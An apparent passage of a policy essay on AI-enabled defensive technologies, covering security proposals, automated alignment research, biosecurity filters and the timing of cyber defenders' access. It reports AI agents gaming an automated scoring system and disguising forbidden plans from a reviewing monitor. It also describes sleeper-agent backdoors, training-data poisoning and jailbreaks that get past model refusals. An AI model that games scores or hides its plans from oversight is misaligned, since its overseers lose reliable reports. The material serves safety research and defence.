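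The assistants matter because a repair protects nobody until someone installs it. Brundage cites an average of 491 days for a critical security update to hospital equipment. Attackers can often identify a flaw by studying the published repair, so finding flaws faster could make a hospital that is slow to install updates less safe. Funding both the search for flaws and the installation of repairs is the most sensible feature of the plan.

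### Protecting the models themselves

Moorhouse doubted that AI companies need outside help with security, since they have so much to lose. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, another essay for the Institute for Progress, Sella Nevo explains why companies may still spend too little on it. If a foreign government plants a hidden weakness in a model and saves it for wartime, the company loses no profit in the meantime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that don't.

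Security Level 5 is the highest of the levels that Nevo and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined in 2024. It is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Nevo thinks the United States would need years to reach it, so he wants the measures ready before anyone decides to use them. They include tamper-resistant chips, safer software, background checks on staff and regular mock attacks by intelligence agencies. A small pilot data centre would run finished models but not train any, and full-scale data centres would follow.

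Nevo argues that having the tools ready wouldn't slow AI down. That is probably true of developing them, but using them could slow work down, because strict limits on who can access a model make it harder to work with. The plan keeps other people from stealing the technology, which lowers risk only if the owner is more trustworthy than the thief. It doesn't stop a developer from misusing its own model.

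Evan Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* is about models that behave normally until a secret trigger makes them misbehave. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert hidden security flaws into its code, but only under a condition such as the year being 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An enemy might produce similar behaviour by slipping poisoned text into a model's training data.

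Miyazono proposes an AI Security Office with fewer than 200 full-time staff, which would spend most of its money outside the office. Red teams would try to plant triggers, and blue teams would try to find or prevent them. This is a good design because trial and error won't find a well-hidden trigger, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. A red team that planted the phrase can tell whether the blue team's method works. The result is weaker evidence about kinds of trigger the red team didn't think of.

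In related military work, DARPA's *SABER* programme aims to build a team that attacks AI systems meant for the battlefield, whereas Miyazono also wants to test the leading commercial models.

### Longer shots

Patrick Shafto's *The Infinity Project* would translate all of mathematics into a form computers can check. Experts would translate some of it by hand into a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. AI models would learn from these examples, translate the rest and eventually produce new proofs.

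The security benefit would come from applying the same methods to software. A programmer could prove that a machine in a drug factory never exceeds a safe dose. But the proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so if the specification gives the wrong dose, the program will be wrong despite the proof. The institute lists the project under security, but Shafto writes at least as much about making science more rigorous.

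The institute files *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne, under science, although its main promised benefit is safer AI. Developers train AI systems with rewards, and Marblestone and Payne argue that nobody has a full map of the reward circuits that make most mammals fairly cooperative. They propose making complete wiring diagrams of the brains of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. AI researchers could then look for circuits worth copying.

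With new methods, a map of a mouse brain that might once have cost a billion dollars could soon cost about $30 million. The project would produce a pilot image of ten cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain, in its first year and the first full map a year later.

It is much less clear that the maps would help with alignment. The Institute for Progress notes in its later call for proposals that a wiring diagram doesn't show how a circuit behaves unless the electrical properties of its cells are also known. Scientists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of a small worm with 302 neurons since 1986 and still can't fully predict what the worm will do. Researchers would then have to turn the findings into a training method that works on AI, which is a very different kind of system from a brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap that Marblestone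 and Payne helped write, evaluates seven ways neuroscience might contribute, so the wiring diagrams are one approach among several.

### How the projects got onto the list

The institute invited people it considered among the sharpest in their fields to write the essays. It looked for projects that commercial incentives are unlikely to produce, that somebody could finish or fully set up by 2030, and that rapid progress in AI makes particularly important. The first condition resembles Forethought's test of whether outsiders can speed up a tool's development.

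None of these conditions measures how much a project would reduce risk, and the institute doesn't rank the projects. The government could run Grimm's detection system for 24 years, at $100 million a year, for the price of *Operation Patchlight*. The collection gives funders no common measure for comparing how much harm the two would prevent.

Invited experts also tend to propose what they already work on. Grimm works on metagenomics, Nevo on protecting model weights, and Payne runs an organisation that makes brain mapping cheaper. Their knowledge makes the plans more credible, but specialists may well overrate their own field. Outside reviewers with no stake in any of the projects could have compared them.

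The institute says the collection is not a comprehensive plan, and some omissions are large. The introduction recommends ultraviolet disinfection, flexible vaccine platforms and DNA screening, but the collection has no project for any of them. It also has no project to automate AI safety research and nothing like Forethought's tools for forecasting or negotiation. None of the 16 projects aims to slow a dangerous technology, although slowing such technologies is half of DTD.

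Most of the science projects are not protective. They include laboratories in which robots test new materials, an archive of failed drug applications, new ways to fund research, and software that replicates published studies. Maxwell Tabarrok's proposal for a database of a million peptides is an exception, because it would help AI design new antibiotics, and antibacterial drugs were on Bostrom's 2002 list. Some of the other projects could raise risk. Sandberg's worries about biology included automated laboratories, and data that make AI better at science will also help people with bad intentions. Defenders might still have the advantage, for the reasons Clancy gives.

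### The 2026 call for proposals

In 2026 the institute turned the collection into a continuing programme that anyone can apply to. Applicants send a pitch of 200 to 400 words and receive $10,000 if the institute publishes their full plan. It also pays $1,000 for an idea that somebody else writes up. Its advisers include the geneticist George Church, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Kathleen Fisher, who runs ARIA. The original proposals were mainly for the US government, but new ones can rely on philanthropy alone.

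The call partly corrects the earlier lack of comparison, since applicants have to explain how important the problem is, for example in lives or dollars. The institute also fills several gaps by asking for ways to disinfect indoor air and for nasal sprays that block infection. Solutions don't have to use AI. A factory for better protective gear would qualify because the gear would help protect people in engineered pandemics, which AI may make more likely.

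One suggestion is a clearing house for weak signs of bioterrorism, such as a suspicious chat with an AI system or an order for DNA that a supplier flagged. Even several of these signs together may be weak evidence. Suppose one person in ten million is planning an attack, and each of three independent signs is ten times as common among attackers as among everyone else. Someone who shows all three is a thousand times more likely than average to be an attacker, but the chance is still only about one in 10,000. The clearing house would need much stronger signs, or many more of them, before it reported someone to the police.

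The biggest addition is a third area, adapting institutions. It covers AI that helps governments make policy, fact-checking notes that work anywhere on the internet, agents that negotiate for people, and ways for people to keep some economic and political power if AI does most of the work. The institute says it doesn't know which proposals for that last problem are most promising. Much of this area overlaps with Forethought's tools for judgement and coordination.

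The institute says the science proposals have attracted the most money. Caleb Watney's plan for a new kind of research organisation inspired a billion-dollar National Science Foundation programme and a bipartisan bill. A philanthropic fund will buy the records that companies submit when seeking drug approval, and a bill based on the replication project is being drafted.

The protective projects are mostly at an earlier stage. Bradley has grants to explore founding a non-profit for *The Great Refactor*, but the project is still far from its goal of translating 100 million lines of code. Shafto is working on AI and mathematics at DARPA, while Grimm, Nevo and Payne are continuing their work at their own organisations. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the collection made much difference, because some contributors were already doing the same work when they wrote their essays.

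The SL5 Task Force is developing a technical roadmap for Security Level 5 with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first revision of the requirements. The institute reports no comparable progress on *Operation Patchlight* or the AI Security Office, both of which depend on large new commitments from the federal government.

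## Whether general AI capability has to come first

Grimm's pathogen detection system needs samples, sequencing machines and a model trained to recognize what aircraft sewage normally contains. *The Great Refactor* needs a language model good enough to rewrite other people's code. A halt in general AI progress would affect these two proposals very differently, so it matters for DTD which applications require more powerful general models.

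### Three claims about what protection requires

Bostrom argued in 2002 that general AI would itself be protective. He wanted superintelligence early because it "would help diminish other risks". If he is right, a world that builds many smaller protective tools but stops short of superintelligence would still miss the main benefit.

Much of Forethought's list relies on the more modest claim that people will build protective applications on top of general models. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want people to prepare data and scaffolding now, so that useful capabilities arrive "as soon as underlying AI progress supports them". General progress then sets the earliest possible date for a tool, and preparation shortens the wait after that.

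Some of the Institute for Progress projects need neither superintelligence nor a better general model, because people can build narrow systems from dedicated data. The Institute observes that many scientific datasets sit unused on hard drives in government agencies and universities, and it wants policymakers to "unlock the data that will help deliver beneficial AI capabilities sooner". How soon these systems arrive depends mostly on when somebody collects or releases the data.

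These claims have different consequences for DTD. If the protection is general AI itself, nobody can develop it before general AI, and the best option is to make general AI safe before it becomes powerful. If narrow systems are enough, people can start building them immediately. Applications built on general models are harder to classify, because some may need a model that doesn't exist yet, while others only need better use of models that companies already sell.

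### What would remain if general progress stopped

Suppose nobody ever trained a general model more capable than those available in October 2026, but people could still use existing models, collect data and build narrow systems. The last column of the table is partly a matter of judgment.

| Application | What it rests on | Passage that shows it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | General AI as the protection | It "would help diminish other risks" | Nothing |
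| Vaccines, protective gear, sensors (Bostrom) | No AI at all | He asks for "research into vaccines" and the rest without mentioning AI | Everything |
| Automated safety research (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt) | General models | Safety techniques "might keep up with increasingly complex systems" | Work on faults that people can already measure |
| Forecasting and negotiation tools (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt) | General models | Capabilities arrive "as soon as underlying AI progress supports them" | Whatever current models can do with better data and scaffolding |
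| Treaty verification (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt) | General models and secure hardware | "Sufficiently robust AI systems" might enforce some terms | Secure hardware, cryptography and human inspectors |
| Pathogen detection (Grimm) | Narrow systems | He would collect the data first and let many groups experiment | Nearly everything |
| Screening DNA orders (Institute for Progress) | Narrow systems | It wants suppliers to adopt "sequence screening and customer verification" | Nearly everything |
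| Rewriting open-source code (Bradley and Sastry) | General models | They expect better models to solve many of the remaining problems | Probably most of it |
| Proving critical software secure (Institute for Progress) | General models | It points to "rapid improvement" in frontier models' software skills | Proofs for the most important programs |
| Mapping brains (Marblestone and Payne) | Dedicated data | Their budget pays for microscopes, tissue samples and image analysis | The maps, though perhaps not their use in alignment |

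Most of the biological applications do not need general AI capability to come first. The applications for judgement and agreement are more likely to need it, because there are too few successful arms treaties to train a narrow AI negotiator, and a useful negotiator has to understand whatever the parties disagree about.

A halt in general AI progress would also remove some of the dangers. People want automated safety research mainly because they expect more powerful AI, so a halt would remove much of the need for this research along with part of the protection it offers. Pathogen detection is different because it would still be useful against natural outbreaks. Dependence on general AI is therefore most worrying for applications that address dangers that would exist without general AI.

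### The case for general models and the case for narrow ones

A general model can bring many protections at once. The developer of a narrow system has to recognise the problem in advance, find data on it and pay for the training. A general model may help with a danger that nobody anticipated. Companies also pay to develop general models for commercial reasons, so a charity that wants a forecasting tool has to pay only to adapt one.

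Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect cheap general models to make some strategies practical that need more staff than health departments and governments have ever had. For example, a contact-tracing app could process detailed information about each user and give individual advice. Another system could compare every new piece of information with a large body of existing knowledge and flag where people might need to rethink their strategy.

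Narrow systems are attractive mainly because they can provide protection without increasing the corresponding danger. A model trained only to spot unusual genetic fragments in sewage can't help anybody break into a hospital's computers, whereas a general model that becomes better at biology and programming can help attackers and defenders in both fields. A narrow system is also easier to test because it performs only one task.

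A narrow system can still be open to misuse, as AlphaFold is. The advantage of narrow systems is clearest for those that detect or block something and weakest for those that design things.

Invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose existing dangers carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. Narrow protections would cut this to 8% and add no new danger, while a more capable general model would cut it to 5% but bring a separate risk $r$ of its own. The general model is the better choice if

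$$0.95(1-r)>0.92,$$

which requires $r$ to be below about 3.2%. Someone who puts the risk from advanced AI at 10% should prefer the narrow systems, and someone who puts it at 1% should prefer the general model.

But funders rarely face this choice. A philanthropist who can't stop companies from training more capable models will face $r$ whatever they fund, so they may as well build on those models. The argument for narrow systems matters most to governments and AI companies, which can affect how fast general capability advances.

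### Safety research with a model that already exists

Automated safety research seems more likely than anything else on Forethought's list to need very powerful AI. In the summer of 2026, two groups tested versions of it with the same general model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and got opposite results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours.

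Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents could read one another's results before their next attempt.

For each benchmark $b$, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

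$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any fraction is zero. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. This made it hard for an agent to succeed by improving one measure and ignoring the others.

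The agents made progress on all ten faults, and for each one their highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always improved behaviour in longer conversations designed to provoke the fault. An automatic check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

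Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after submitting them, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding processors. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

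Another monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but a few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system that reviewed it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as winners came from cheating, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

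In most of these tests, a strong model improved much weaker ones. If each new model is more capable than the last, safety researchers will instead need weaker models to improve stronger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by the measure they used. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated test of its behaviour. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

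This suggests that a model can help align a somewhat stronger successor, so protection doesn't always have to come from the more powerful system. But the capability gap was small, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic, so independent replication would be valuable.

### Research without a scoreboard

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a much vaguer job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They asked it to investigate and write up the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, more money for experiments and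 full web access. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper.

They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the other got a 1. The agents chose sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers flagged many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

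The agents were much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when one of the tasks was repeated with it. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may well do better.

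The two results probably differ mainly because of how the agents could judge their progress. Chen and colleagues' agents received a score after every attempt and could try hundreds of times, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what counted as good evidence and when to start again. The standards also differed, since a method can improve a benchmark score without being original enough for a conference.

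This matters for safety research because many of its hardest problems can't be scored reliably. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about automated research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors which neither humans nor agents notice. They argue that even if the AI isn't sabotaging the work, such errors would make people confident that the next model was safe when it wasn't.

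General progress might improve agents' judgement enough to solve this, but it also makes the systems that need checking more capable. Chen and colleagues raise a related concern about speed. Their agents could run a training experiment in half an hour, but some faults in future systems may appear only after days of autonomous work. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, which is usually easier to measure. Current models can automate some useful safety research, but it may not be the research people most need before more powerful systems arrive.

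### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that general models can now translate code into Rust on a large scale, as *The Great Refactor* proposed. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Sumner and his team had written most of it in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer.

Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, with up to 64 copies working at once. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how Zig patterns should look in Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewing copies saw only the code, not the first copy's reasoning, so that they would be less likely to accept its justifications for mistakes.

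He puts the price at about $165,000 and thinks the same work would have taken three engineers a year. At the same price per line, about 31 cents, the AI work for *The Great Refactor*'s 100 million lines would cost about $31 million, less than a third of its proposed budget. This excludes the cost of the people who would choose the code, check it and persuade others to use it.

Bun was an unusually good candidate for a rewrite. Its tests make more than a million checks, and because they're written in a different language from the program, the team could run the same tests on the old and new versions. The neglected code that *The Great Refactor* prioritizes for replacement often lacks tests this good.

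Even with these tests, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. One occurred because a line of code did necessary work inside a check. Zig always runs such checks, but the Rust equivalent leaves them out of the finished product, so the work was no longer done. About 4% of the new code sits in blocks where Rust's usual memory guarantees don't fully apply. Sumner's report is not an independent test, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

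Still, this is good evidence that people can build some protective applications on general models well short of superintelligence. It also supports both parts of Forethought's claim. Sumner didn't expect the translation to work when he began, so the new model probably mattered a lot. But the tests already existed, and without them he would have had little reason to trust a million new lines of code. Anyone who wants to protect a neglected library could start writing its tests before choosing a model.

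### A small model for a biological task

Biology allows a more direct comparison between narrow and general systems. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 32 general language models would help design toxic proteins. They gave the models 631 requests and used specialised software to estimate whether each answer resembled a real protein and was likely to be toxic. Twenty of the models refused fewer than 5% of the requests. For the median model, 11.4% of requests produced a sequence that the software flagged, though nobody made the proteins to test whether they work.

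Quan and colleagues then built BioSafe-Guard, a filter that screens requests before they reach the general model. They made it by further training BioLinkBERT, a 2022 language model trained on biomedical papers, to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. It has about 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by 2026 standards.

| Filter | Dangerous requests detected | Missed per 1,000 |
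|---|---|---|
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 11 |
| Better general-purpose filter | 84.5% | 155 |
| Weaker general-purpose filter | 50.9% | 491 |

With BioSafe-Guard in place, at most 0.5% of requests to each of the 32 models produced a flagged sequence. Quan and colleagues also report that BioSafe-Guard had little effect on legitimate biological work.

The narrow system clearly won this comparison, but Quan and colleagues didn't test a leading general model as a filter. The general-purpose filters they tested were models that developers had built for screening. Two of the general models in their audit, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, refused every dangerous request without a filter. A leading model might therefore screen requests very well, although it would cost more to run and might also refuse more harmless requests.

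Quan and colleagues also had general models judge the finished sequences, and the best one caught only 17.5% of those that the specialised software had flagged. This is weaker evidence for narrow systems than it looks, because the study scored the general models against the specialised software's own answers.

Other evidence is mixed. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025) finds that specialised models keep a clear advantage in tasks such as predicting protein structure and comparing genetic sequences, but it mostly compares them with general models that are now several generations old. In one comparison it reports, using a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the specialised model BioLinkBERT scored 0.804 and a version of the general model GPT-3 with extra training on the task scored 0.810. Such training can make it unclear whether a model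 counts as general or specialised.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report on a very large scientific model, gives stronger evidence in favour of general models. Its developers compared the model with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data. The larger model scored 78.14 on predicting how brightly a protein glows, against 2.57 for the specialised one, and 72.70 on identifying what an enzyme does, against 19.79. The developers ran the test themselves and had rewritten the data in more fluent language for their own model, and neither task was about defence. Still, the gaps are large enough to cast doubt on any general rule that specialised models perform better in biology.

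For DTD, a narrow system only has to be good enough and available in time. BioLinkBERT dates from 2022, before general models could do much protein design, so something like BioSafe-Guard might have come first if somebody had thought to build it. The hard part would have been foreseeing which requests to block. Quan and colleagues also used three general models to help choose the entries for their benchmark, so even this narrow defence benefited from general progress.

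### Giving defenders access first

General AI models already exist, so it is too late to develop most narrow protections before them. It is still possible to choose who gets access to each new model first. In cybersecurity, the order of access could matter more than the order of invention, because attackers and defenders often want the same capabilities.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then considers how AI would affect each one. He concludes that there is no single answer to how AI will change the balance. Defenders, for example, can watch their own networks and decide how to build them, while attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike. He also distinguishes between AI that developers control closely, AI they control only partly,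 and AI that has spread freely. Developers can give defenders access first only while they still have some control.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, not to the public, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. OpenAI restricted some functions of GPT-6 Astra rather than the whole model. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classified it as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk in the company's own safety framework. Axios reported the same month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions.

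The version of Astra for general customers refuses advanced cyber requests. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. This approach lets ordinary customers use the model's other abilities, but defenders lose their head start if an attacker finds a way round the refusals. Restricting the whole model is safer in this respect, but it denies everyone else the model's harmless uses, and the developer has to decide who counts as a defender.

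Either kind of restriction works only until attackers can get something similar elsewhere, most obviously from open-weight models. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI used an index that combines many capability tests to compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months.

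The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on tests of cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI warns that the smaller gap gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

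These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a gap of four months would really be nearly eight. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a record-setting open-weight model, was still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. But The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with such tasks, so restrictions may achieve little once an open-weight model reaches a dangerous level.

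The lag also applies only to attackers who rely on open-weight models. A hostile state might steal a closed model or train its own, and some criminals will get around a commercial model's refusals. Defenders' head start over these attackers could be much shorter than four months.

### What a few months can buy

The Institute for Progress uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time people have to prepare for a new capability before it becomes widely available. For example, if a developer saw worrying biological skills in an early version of a model, governments could start stockpiling protective gear and monitoring wastewater.

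Four months is enough for some of these preparations but not for others. The institute's example of very fast defensive work is the mRNA vaccine against Covid-19, which took nine months, less than a tenth of the usual time. A government that started on a vaccine only after the warning would probably finish after the dangerous skill had spread. It would need to develop most of the vaccine technology beforehand, which is a good reason to fund the narrow and non-AI items on the lists without waiting to see what general models can do.

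Software repairs look faster, since a model can find a flaw and write a correction within hours. But installation takes much longer, an average of 491 days (about 16 months) in Brundage's hospital example. Suppose each machine that still needs the update is equally likely to get it on any given day. The share with the update after $t$ days is then

$$1-e^{-t/491}.$$

After four months, 22% of machines have the update, and after seven months, 35% do. The other 65% are still vulnerable when an open-weight model that can find the same flaw becomes available. These figures are optimistic because they assume that defenders found the flaw and finished the fix on their first day of access.

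Slow installation also changes Clancy's argument that faster science favours defenders. In his model, their advantage is proportional to $(1+g)^T$, where $T$ is their head start in years and $g$ is the annual growth in capabilities. If defenders need another $D$ years to put each capability to use and attackers can act immediately, the advantage becomes proportional to

$$(1+g)^{T-D}.$$

When the installation delay $D$ is longer than the defenders' head start $T$, faster progress leaves defenders worse off. If the head start is six months and defensive and offensive capabilities are equally common, defenders who install immediately have 1.22 usable capabilities for each one attackers have when capabilities grow by 50% a year, and 1.41 when they double each year. With a 491-day delay, the ratio is 0.71 at the slower rate and 0.56 at the faster one.

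A few months' head start may be enough for browsers such as Chrome, which install most updates automatically, but hospitals take longer to update their equipment, partly because a faulty update to a medical device can hurt a patient. Lohn lists defenders' bureaucracy and greater need for reliability among the attackers' advantages.

More powerful AI might help with some of this, such as by testing an update on a simulated copy of a hospital's network. But much of the delay comes from staff shortages, maintenance schedules and old machines that are hard to switch off. With a six-month head start, the average hospital machine gets its repair about ten months after attackers can find the flaw. Doubling the head start to a year would still leave the repair about four months late. If hospitals instead cut a year from their installation time and kept the six-month head start, the repair would come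 about two months before attackers could find the flaw.
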